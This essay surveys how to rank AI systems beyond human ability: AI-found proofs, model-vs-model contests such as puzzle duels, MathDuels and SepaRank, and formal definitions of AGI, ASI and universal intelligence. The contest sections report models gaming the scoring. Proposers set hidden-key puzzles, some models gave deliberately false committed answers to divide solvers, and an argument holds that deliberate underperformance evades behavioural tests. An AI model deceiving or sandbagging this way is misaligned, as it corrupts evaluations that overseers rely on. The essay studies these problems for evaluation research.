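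The number of problems also depends partly on how they are counted. A stronger version of the hypothesis implies the original, so disproving the original disproves both, and one could count that as one result or two. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems at will, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but that the vast majority aren't worth attention because they reveal nothing further.

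Cost can at least be measured in dollars. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. But nobody knows what it would have cost mathematicians to reach those results unaided, because they had not solved the problems.

### What mathematicians still do better

Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he has underestimated AI before, which is a reason for caution. He recalls in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, it was finding the proofs itself, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next. People haven't solved P versus NP either, so the problem doesn't show that they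 are ahead of AI.

Much of the skill in mathematics may lie in choosing definitions and deciding which questions deserve an answer, rather than in solving stated problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a piece of his own research in which the rest followed almost by itself once he had the right definitions.

Human mathematicians also have an advantage in explaining proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She described its central construction as "alien craziness" and suspects that a more natural proof exists. This advantage may not hold against every AI model, since Fortnow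 thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does.

No program can check whether a definition is fruitful or an explanation clear. Comparing people with machines on these skills therefore requires expert judges, which again raises the difficulty that mathematics had seemed to avoid. Later work gives a partial check, because a good definition makes further theorems easier to prove, but the benefit can take decades to become apparent.

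### Dividing the credit

Often a person and a machine solved these problems together, though the discussion so far has treated the machine as the only solver. If a mathematician plans a proof and a model supplies one missing step, the result shows that the pair can do what people alone had not done, but it doesn't show that the model ranks above the mathematician.

In some cases the person adds very little. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes a method of finding a nice open problem, pasting it into a model with a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems close to such a case. Anthropic's model had the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Because the two companies' systems reached the same result separately, the particular people guiding them probably mattered little beyond choosing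 the problem.

Other cases are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, the division of credit could decide who receives a million dollars. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, told the BBC that its rules predate AI and that the institute had not yet decided.

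University departments face the same difficulty when they hire. Fortnow expects that once departments judge authors by their statements about AI help, authors will word those statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes guidelines from a group of theorists who would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

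A cleaner test would give the same problem to the model alone and to the person without the model. Testing the model alone is easy, but the person has to attempt the problem before the proof is public. For the most famous problems, the only substitute for that attempt is the long record of people who tried without a model and failed.

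## Exams that models set for one another

A mathematician can check a proof that nobody had managed to find, but most tests still depend on people to write the questions and mark the answers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) share Manheim's worry that people will become unable to do this as models improve, and expect that people will also struggle to tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Models may then have to test one another.

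*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1535 contest in which two Italian mathematicians set problems for each other. Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, and each left thirty problems with a notary. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) points out that the public could confirm the win without following the reasoning, because anyone could check the solutions. The duel settled who was better but not by how much, because no finite rating gap fits a score of 30 to 0.

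### Duels between models

Henniger and Poesia staged similar duels between 18 models. In each round, one model writes a short program that returns true or false, along with an input that makes it return true. The other model sees only the program and has to find an input that works. Running the program shows whether each input is correct. The proposer scores if its opponent fails, but the opponent scores if the proposer's own input is wrong.

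The tournament of 918 duels cost about $2,400. GPT-5.4 finished first, about 300 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5. Setting good puzzles was harder than solving them. Opponents solved 56 percent of the puzzles, and the proposer's own solution failed in another 28 percent of cases.

In MathDuels, 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted the other models' problems. Problems by the two newest models were more than three times as likely as the rest to be too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, so the exam got harder without human help. GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author. Xu and colleagues count the two roles equally, which puts Gemini first by 1919 to 1870. If solving counted for three quarters of the total, GPT-5.4 would be just ahead.

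### How a duel goes wrong

A proposer can win a duel by asking "What number am I thinking of?" The example comes from *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post by the team behind the rival contest SepaRank. Making the proposer commit to an answer in advance doesn't help, because the opponent still has no way to work out the number.

Puzzles with a hidden key are harder to rule out. A model can multiply two large primes and give its opponent the product to factorise. The answer is easy to check and the question contains everything needed to find it, but the model that set the problem never had to solve it.

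The strongest proposers in Henniger and Poesia's tournament favoured puzzles of this kind. Hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse, appeared in 48 percent of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and cryptography in 51 percent of GPT-5.5's. To check that the puzzles were solvable, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4's opponents had failed on 431 of its valid puzzles, and it solved 332 of those from scratch. The other 99, or 23 percent, may have been hard only because GPT-5.4 had started from the answer. The true share could be higher, since a model may guess its own past choices more easily than a rival would.

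Programs and mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check. A question about history or strategy usually doesn't, so someone has to mark it. The SepaRank team warns that a model acting as judge would have to be at least as capable as the contestants, and that it might favour models from its own family. Even MathDuels uses one of its contestants, GPT-5.4, to throw out faulty problems and settle disputed answers. This seems to have done little harm, although the model used to check its work was another contestant. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the work on 414 problems, and the two models agreed 97.5 percent of the time on which to exclude.

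### SepaRank, step by step

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a contest that needs no judge. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer that the other models can't see. Each model in a panel of solvers states a probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer scores more points the further apart these probabilities are, and each solver loses more points the further its probability is from the committed answer.

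Let $p_i$ be the probability that solver $i$ states, $\bar p$ the average over all $m$ solvers, and $y$ the committed answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

$$\text{proposer's reward} = \frac{4}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar p)^2, \qquad \text{loss of solver } i = (p_i - y)^2.$$

The reward is four times the variance of the probabilities, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The solver's loss is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. This encourages honest forecasts, because a solver that estimates a 70 percent chance of yes minimizes its expected loss by stating 0.7.

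One question from the trial was whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does, in French Guiana. Suppose five solvers state the probabilities in the table.

| Solver | Stated probability of yes | Loss if the proposer committed to yes | Loss if the proposer committed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
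| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The average probability is 0.6 and the variance is 0.112, so the proposer earns 0.448. Every model takes a turn as proposer in each round. Its score for the round is the average of how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's mean as a proposer and as a solver. The final ranking is based on the sum of these scores across rounds.

A proposer no longer gains by asking about a secret number. If it asks whether the number is even, sensible solvers all give a probability of 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer gets no reward. A hidden key fails for the same reason, as long as none of the solvers can find it. In the trial, a small model gave 0.5 when asked whether the 1000th decimal digit of pi is odd, because it couldn't work out the digit.

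This defence depends on solvers giving probabilities near 0.5 when they can't determine the answer. GPT-4o mini favoured the wrong answer 40 percent of the time while remaining confident, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A meaningless question scores 0.16 if four solvers answer 0.5 and an overconfident fifth answers 1. To limit this, the contest gradually draws more of its panels from the best-scoring models.

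The size of a reward also depends on how many facts the proposer combines in one question. Suppose that one solver is 99 percent sure of each fact on a list and another is 90 percent sure. With just these two on the panel, a question about one fact earns less than 0.01. If the proposer asks whether twenty such facts are all true, and the facts are independent, the probabilities fall to about 0.82 and 0.12 and the reward rises to 0.48, although the solvers' knowledge hasn't changed. The SepaRank team thinks that bundling may be a legitimate way to make a question harder. That is reasonable for finding out which solver is better, but it means that the reward doesn't measure the gap between them in a fixed unit.

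### The trial and the false answers

Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers on each panel. They did this with questions in ordinary language and again with short Python programs that output 1 or 0. Even in the program games, the solvers had to predict the answer the proposer had committed to, which could differ from the program's real output. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last.

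SepaRank's ranking of models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.94 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it measures much the same thing as those benchmarks, at least over this range. But almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in roughly the right order. People also wrote the benchmarks, so the correlation can't show that SepaRank still works where people can no longer write the questions.

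In the program games, proposers committed to the program's actual output in 87 percent of proposals. The other proposals earned them 2.4 times as much. This is surprising because the reward formula does not include the committed answer. In the example about France, the proposer earns 0.448 whether it commits to yes or no.

The SepaRank team suggests that false answers divide the panel because some solvers work out what the program does while others expect a trick. Another possible explanation is that some false answers were mistakes, since a program confusing enough to mislead its author would probably divide the solvers too. Mistakes are unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's behaviour, though. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, the model committed to a false answer 41 percent of the time and switched between true and false answers on the same type of program.

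A false answer also helps the proposer by raising its rivals' losses, because the ranking is relative. In the table, it raises the solvers' average loss from 0.27 to 0.47, and the increase falls on the solvers that had the geography right.

SepaRank therefore measures both a model's knowledge and how well it predicts the answers other models will commit to. In a separate run, in which models could reason in writing and see who had set each question, one proposer kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and committing to yes. Kimi K2.7 detected the pattern and gave yes a probability of 1, regardless of the date. The SepaRank team wants to measure this ability to predict rivals, but the ranking also depends on a separate trait, the willingness to give false answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best record as a solver in the program games but came fifth overall. It committed to the true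 output 97.5 percent of the time, and 92 percent of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the computation to the solvers. Its lower overall rank partly reflects how it played, and a model trained to be more deceptive could overtake it without having any more knowledge.

Scoring solvers against a program's real output would remove the incentive to guess what the proposer will claim. But open questions, for which a contest without a judge is most useful, have no such output.

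### People as judges of narrow objections

Marro and colleagues keep people in the process but give them a smaller task. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether a particular counterexample refutes one of its steps. In their method, an answer counts as correct unless another model raises a specific objection to it and the objection holds up.

A model writes a question and answers it. The other models may object to the question or the answer, and one successful objection removes the question from the exam, so the first model can't gain from a false answer. A second model then answers the question. The first model must either accept this answer or point to an error or a gap in it, and the two can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. A panel of other models decides who is right, and people step in if the panel is not unanimous.

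Eight models took part, with questions from 44 areas of mathematics. People had to settle an objection to an answer in only 44 of the 2,464 question-model pairings. The resulting ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions.

To imitate a future in which people are much weaker than the models they judge, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak models. The ranking barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but people had settled so few disputes that different verdicts could hardly have changed it. All eight models, including the weakest, mostly agreed with the human verdicts on those disputes, which is more telling than the stable ranking.

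An answer can also survive because every critic missed the same error. Marro and colleagues found that 4.2 percent of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the strongest models the figure was at most 0.4 percent. That is reassuring, but models that make the same mistake would not contradict each other. The method also works only in subjects where someone can point to the error in a wrong answer, which is common in mathematics and programming but rarer in policy or creative writing.

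### What an examiner can perceive

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) gives a general argument about the limits of any examiner. Suppose an examiner who can't tell red from green shows people coloured cards and asks them to hand back a matching one. Someone who confuses blue with yellow, which the examiner can tell apart, will eventually hand back a card that looks wrong to the examiner. But someone with the examiner's red-green confusion and someone with perfect colour vision can both pass every time, so the examiner can't rank them, however many cards they match.

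Mahran proves a version of this for any examiner and any set of inputs. A pass shows that the examinee can draw at least the distinctions the examiner draws, but puts no upper limit on what else it can distinguish. A sharper examiner helps, but pushing the examinee harder doesn't. A second copy of the same examiner adds nothing, though several examiners with different blind spots can together distinguish things that none of them could alone.

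Contests between models avoid part of this problem. A person can tell who won a chess game by recognising checkmate, without understanding the moves that led to it. Anyone can also see that a program returned true, so the puzzle duels can rank models whose reasoning no person could follow. Marro and colleagues' method relies on a model to point out an error that a person can recognise but might never have found. Mahran says his main result doesn't cover two agents arguing before a judge.

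The same limit applies at the top of the ranking. If only the proposer can understand a SepaRank question, every solver should state the same probability and the proposer scores nothing. The best model therefore has to ask questions that divide weaker models, which it can do equally well whether it is slightly or enormously better than they are. In the puzzle duels, GPT-5.4 solved 98.9 percent of its opponents' valid puzzles, so those puzzles could hardly have distinguished it from a much stronger solver. All these contests also depend on models trying to win. A model that deliberately lost would get a low rating, and Mahran shows that no test of behaviour alone can distinguish a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one from the weaker model itself.

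### No people in the pool

None of these contests ranks a model above people, because no person competed. Henniger and Poesia gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a rating of 1000 because its name came first in alphabetical order, and Xu and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast a rating of 1500. These levels are as arbitrary as those of the chess engine lists, so GPT-5.4's rating of 2268 in MathDuels does not show how a mathematician would do.

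*Measuring ASI*, a blog post, proposes that an AI system should write a test for people. The test would need a safeguard against questions that rely on secrets or hidden keys, since people can't guess a random number or factorise a huge one. Romero (2026), in *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, would instead use levels based on how rare success is, which run out where nobody can succeed.

A simpler link would be to have mathematicians attempt some of the MathDuels problems. The models' results already give each problem a difficulty, so a person who solved some problems and failed others would get a rating on the same scale. If the mathematicians solved none, the models would clearly rank higher, but the size of the lead would be unknown, as with Fior's score of zero. The mathematicians could also set problems, which might reveal areas where people still do better.

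Even then, people may not find the problems hard in the same order as models do. GPT-5.2 wrote one problem in advanced topology that 17 of 19 models solved, and a two-sentence problem about the number of ways to colour a 12-sided figure with three colours that only 11 of 19 solved. Most people couldn't understand the first problem but could at least start the second by drawing the figure. If such reversals are common, a person's rating will depend on which problems they get, just as their place on Epoch AI's index would depend on the choice of benchmarks.

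## Definitions of general intelligence that extend past humans

Claims about general ability often leave open which tasks count. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and several cover ability beyond that of the best people alive.

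### When every weighting agrees

Suppose that a person and a system take three tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second test | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Third test | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Average with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The system leads when the first test carries less than 50% of the total weight, as it does when all three tests count equally. The person leads when the first test carries more than 60%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two tests.

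A reversal like this is possible whenever each side leads on at least one test. The person wins overall if nearly all the weight is on a test that the person wins, and the system wins overall if nearly all the weight is on a test that the system wins. If one side dominates, it wins under any positive weights because it scores at least as high as the other on every test. This is the only case in which all positive weightings agree on a winner.

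Dominance also needs only an ordinal scale on each test. Suppose a new marking scheme for the first test lowers the system's score from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves the person's at 0.9. The person still wins that test and loses the other two, but now has the higher equal-weight average, 0.67 to the system's 0.65. Averages are reliable only if the gaps between scores are meaningful on every test and comparable across tests.

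Dominance is a hard standard to meet because a long list of tasks nearly always contains an exception. A system with a 99 percent chance of beating a person at each task, independently of the others, has a 37 percent chance of winning all of a hundred tasks and about one chance in 23,000 of winning all of a thousand. Results on real tests are correlated, which improves these odds, but a single loss still rules out dominance.

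When neither agent dominates, we can calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order. With equal weights, the system's leads on the second and third tests add up to 0.75 and its deficit on the first is 0.3, a ratio of 2.5. The system stays ahead overall if each test's weight is multiplied or divided by less than $\sqrt{2.5}$, about 1.6. In general, if an agent's weighted leads add up to $G$ and its weighted deficits to $L$, it stays ahead under changes of up to a factor $k$ in either direction when $G/L > k^2$.

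### Definitions that require a lead in almost every field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, while Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital allows none. Bostrom's definition is easier to satisfy and still doesn't require weighting the domains, but it does require a way to count them. A system that is far ahead in 19 of 20 domains leads in 95 percent of them. If someone splits the remaining domain into ten, the same system leads in 19 of 29, or 66 percent.

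"Greatly exceeds" also requires at least a rough idea of the size of the gap. A chess engine that can start without a rook and still beat a grandmaster greatly exceeds the grandmaster on any reasonable reading. Bostrom also described a narrower kind of superintelligence that can do everything a person can do, only much faster. Its lead can be measured as a ratio of speeds. A system that did a year of someone's work in a day would be 365 times as fast, but that ratio wouldn't show whether it could do anything the person couldn't.

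"Levels of AGI", a paper by Google researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes a scale of levels for both narrow and general systems. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to qualify for it.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
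| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*AGI Defined* placed the large models available when it was published at the first general level. Percentiles depend only on order, so a new marking scheme that preserves the order does not change them. But the general levels also need a list of tasks to define "most", and a reference group for each task, such as surgeons for surgery and translators for translation.

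This makes the middle levels harder to reach than they sound. Half of all surgeons are at or above the median for surgeons, and the same is true of translators, but hardly anyone reaches the median in both professions. A system at the second general level would have a wider range of skills than any individual, even if it were only average in each profession.

Level 5, the top level, includes both a system that barely beats the best person at every task and one that can solve problems in a minute that whole professions have failed to solve. The scale can therefore place a system above people, but it can't rank two systems that are both at level 5.

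In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in effect add a further level. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first one to be superhuman at many of them. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The limit to 2010 technology matters because the experts could otherwise build an ASI and give it the problem.

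Genewein and colleagues also consider counting a system as an ASI once a large group of people working with it achieves no more than the system does alone. This definition needs no fixed human group for comparison, and it extends Arbital's grade "efficient", where human advice adds nothing, from one domain to all of them. They prefer the first definition because they think the second could set the bar much higher, if people working with an AI can keep improving on what it does alone, and that readers might wrongly infer that people would no longer have a role.

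Like Bostrom's definition, the DeepMind version needs a way to rank performance on each task and a way to count tasks. It doesn't need task weights or exact gaps in performance. Its weakness is that nobody can assemble the group from 2010. In mathematics, the record of failed attempts at famous problems is a fair substitute, but most fields have no such record.

### Universal intelligence

In 2007 two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a measure that needs neither a list of tasks nor a human reference group. Both are also co-authors of the DeepMind report. Their measure, universal intelligence, is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks:

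$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The agent $\pi$ is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward after each action, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a program could run. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for a 1,024th as much as one that takes 10. The length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to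 infinity.

The formula strongly favours simple environments. Suppose there are only two, one of 3 bits and one of 10 bits. Agent A gets a reward of 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second, for a total of $0.6/8 = 0.075$. Agent B gets 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second, for a total of $0.5/8 + 1/1024$, or about 0.063. Agent A ranks higher, although B has mastered the harder environment and is only slightly behind in the easier one.

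The shortest program for chess, including an opponent, probably takes a few thousand bits, so chess would add less than $2^{-1000}$ to any agent's score. Most tasks that people care about are at least as complicated. An agent could therefore be better than everyone at all these tasks and still rank below a person because it did slightly worse in some very simple environment.

The formula gives every agent a number, so it provides a total order. The gaps between scores also have meaning. If one picks environments at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, an agent with a score of 0.4 has twice the expected reward of an agent with 0.2. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world, with simpler ones more probable at the start, and revises the probabilities after each observation. It then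 chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

AIXI has the best weighted average performance across environments, but a specialist can beat it in a particular one. Genewein and colleagues note that a large neural network may also do better than AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but they add that the fair comparison is with AIXI after it has seen the same training data.

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in score. Given a reference machine, the formula establishes a ranking that extends above humans, but nobody has yet calculated the universal intelligence of a person or of any current model.

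### A different reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes the weight given to each environment. Suppose environment X takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and environment Y takes 20, and on another machine the lengths are reversed. On the first machine, an agent that masters only X scores 1,024 times as high as an agent that masters only Y. On the second, the ratio is reversed.

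In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any behaviour a program can carry out, however foolish, some reference machine gives that behaviour a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe worlds that punish an agent forever if it departs from the behaviour. Even an agent that does nothing can therefore rank near the top. An AIXI designed for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is entirely subjective.

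They also proved that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice from then on, and another rewards the second's. How agents rank across all these environments therefore always depends on how the environments are weighted.

One reply is that the choice of reference machine makes only a limited difference. Any reference machine can run programs written for another by using a translating program of fixed length. If the translator is $c$ bits long, switching machines changes no environment's complexity by more than $c$. A few thousand extra bits are negligible in a very long description. The effect on prediction is also limited, since a predictor that starts from a poor machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

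A ranking of agents has no such protection. A change of $c$ bits can multiply or divide a weight by $2^c$, so by the earlier rule an agent's lead is safe only if its weighted leads exceed its weighted deficits by a factor of more than $2^{2c}$. With a translator of just 10 bits, that factor is about a million, and real translators are far longer. Unlike a predictor, an agent may also be unable to recover from early mistakes, because one bad action can close off all later rewards.

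Another reply is to pick a natural machine, which would rule out contrived ones such as a machine whose shortest programs penalize activity. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried letting machines simulate one another at random, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to simulate, and proved that the process never settles into fixed probabilities. The choice among plainly reasonable machines could still change close rankings.

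The more convincing reply accepts that the measure depends on the choice of machine. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing which worlds matter, and people who care about the actual world can choose accordingly. Genewein and colleagues lean toward this reply. They mention the translation argument but concede that the choice may matter in practice, and they suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also suggest restricting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, or giving those tasks more weight. This makes the ranking more relevant but brings back the disagreement about weights from the three-test example.

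### A continuum past people

DeepMind's researchers use universal intelligence to support the view that ability rises continuously from below the human level to AIXI, with AGI and ASI as regions along the way. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay, opens with this continuum and describes the range beyond AGI as a subject for empirical research. The June report describes its use of the universal intelligence score as "not literal". Because the score has no natural break at the human level, the researchers see no need for sharp thresholds.

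Taken literally, a continuum needs a total order, and the choice of reference machine affects that order. Two systems somewhere between AGI and ASI could swap places if the machine changes. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have jagged profiles, ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, which is when the weights matter. Their definition of ASI is much less sensitive to the weighting, because a system that beats tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything will come out ahead under any weighting that people are likely to propose.

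Their case for progress past the human level does not depend on the formula either. They list advantages of digital systems that increase with more computing, such as reading speed, size of working memory and exact copying, all of which can be measured in ordinary units. A system that reads several books in a few seconds reads faster than any human, and confirming this requires no theory of intelligence. An organisation could also become more capable by running more copies of one system, although no copy would be more intelligent than before.

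The report's discussion of the pace of progress requires a measure of how far apart capability levels are, as well as their order. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. In their analysis, capability grows linearly if each equal step requires several times more computing than the last, and exponentially if capability is proportional to computing.

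Linear growth differs from exponential growth only on a scale where the distances between scores are meaningful. Computing power can be measured on such a scale, but "new capabilities" can't yet. Universal intelligence would provide one, at least for a fixed reference machine. Exponential growth on that scale could not last, however, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. A system could also keep improving on tasks that matter to people while its score barely changed.

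### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the idea of a general ability. They argue that people are specialists whom evolution fitted for survival in the physical world, and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen. People consider him extremely good because they compare him with other people, but programs that play far better are not hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that all people are bad at chess, including Carlsen, though he is much less bad than others.

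Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. On their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that a brain with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree mostly about whether "general" describes what a brain could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has.

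The outcome of that dispute matters little for ranking capability above the human level, because a system can beat people at every human task even if those tasks are a small fraction of all possible tasks. The Carlsen example depends on such a ranking, since calling him bad at chess makes sense only in comparison with stronger players.

A more serious argument against a general ranking comes from the "no free lunch" theorems. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if all possible problems are equally likely, any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average. The same thing happens in prediction. Suppose a learner sees the first of three yes-or-no answers and has to predict the other two. One learner always predicts that they will match the first, and another always predicts that they will differ from it. If all eight possible sets of answers are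 equally likely, each learner gets one of the two predictions right on average, so neither ranks higher.

The tie depends on assuming that all eight sets are equally likely, which means earlier answers don't help predict later ones. If "all yes" and "all no" are together as likely as the other six sets combined, the learner that expects a match gets 1.33 predictions right on average and the other gets 0.67. The real world has many such regularities. The theorem is therefore compatible with ranking agents by how well they do in worlds like this one, but it shows that any such ranking relies on an assumption about which problems are likely to arise.

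Universal intelligence explicitly makes such an assumption by treating simple environments as more likely, so the theorem does not apply to it. Goldfeder and colleagues give another version of the argument, in which an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They conclude that no agent can perform well across all computable environments, and they include Legg and Hutter's definition among those that fail because they are infeasible.

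The energy argument works only if each task needs its own share of the resources, but learning to read helps with thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but note that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. They expect a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist system, unless it develops specialised parts. Claude models, which are built for general use, produced some of the most striking mathematical proofs of 2026, which suggests that breadth is not always a handicap. Such models may well have specialised parts, however, and that possibility makes the prediction hard to refute.

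A scale can rank agents even if none of them can reach its top, just as we can rank runners by their 100-metre times though nobody can finish in zero seconds. An unreachable top is therefore also a weak objection to a scale.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a target. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. Like the strict Arbital definition, this requires a system to outperform people at every human task, but only after it has had time to learn the task. The definition therefore requires only that performance can be ranked within each task. Taken literally, it can't be met for games like noughts and crosses because, unlike Arbital's, it makes no exception for optimal play.

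Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. Time has a true zero and a fixed unit, so it is meaningful to say that one system learns a task twice as fast as another. But combining results across tasks still requires weights. Suppose one learner needs 10 hours for a language and 40 for a game, and another needs 30 and 15. With equal weights, the second is faster overall, at 45 hours to 50. If the language counts double, the first is faster, at 60 to 75. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the comparison to useful tasks, but they leave open how to define usefulness.

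The result also depends on how speed is measured. A program that plays a million games overnight learns quickly if speed is measured in hours, but slowly if it is measured in games. A system that has already met a task in training may appear to learn it immediately. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to their own, tries to correct for this by accounting for a learner's built-in knowledge and experience. If people can never reach some level, such as Stockfish's in chess, the ratio of learning times is infinite and the size of the lead is again unknown.

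### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to speaking of amounts of intelligence. He cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But replacing each number on that scale with 10 raised to that number would keep the models in the same order and make intelligence directly proportional to resources. Brock objects that nobody has shown which scale is right.

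Brock takes his standard from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be ordered and larger amounts are made up of smaller ones. Length meets this standard, since two short rods laid end to end make a longer one. Michell charged that psychologists had designed tests without ever establishing that the things they measure are quantities. Brock notes that an IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Like Stevens, he uses the scratch test for minerals as his example of a scale that gives only order.

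In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that gaps can be established without laying rods end to end, because the order of combined results can be enough. If success rates for many test-takers on many tests followed certain patterns, they would fix an interval scale for ability. One of these patterns is that all test-takers find the same tests harder. The fitted curves for Epoch AI's index don't follow this pattern. A model with an index of 150 should score 72 percent on the original ARC puzzles and 59 percent on WeirdML, while a model at 140 should score 24 and 39 percent, so the puzzles are the easier test only for the stronger model. Brock therefore seems to be right that nobody has yet established general ability as a quantity.

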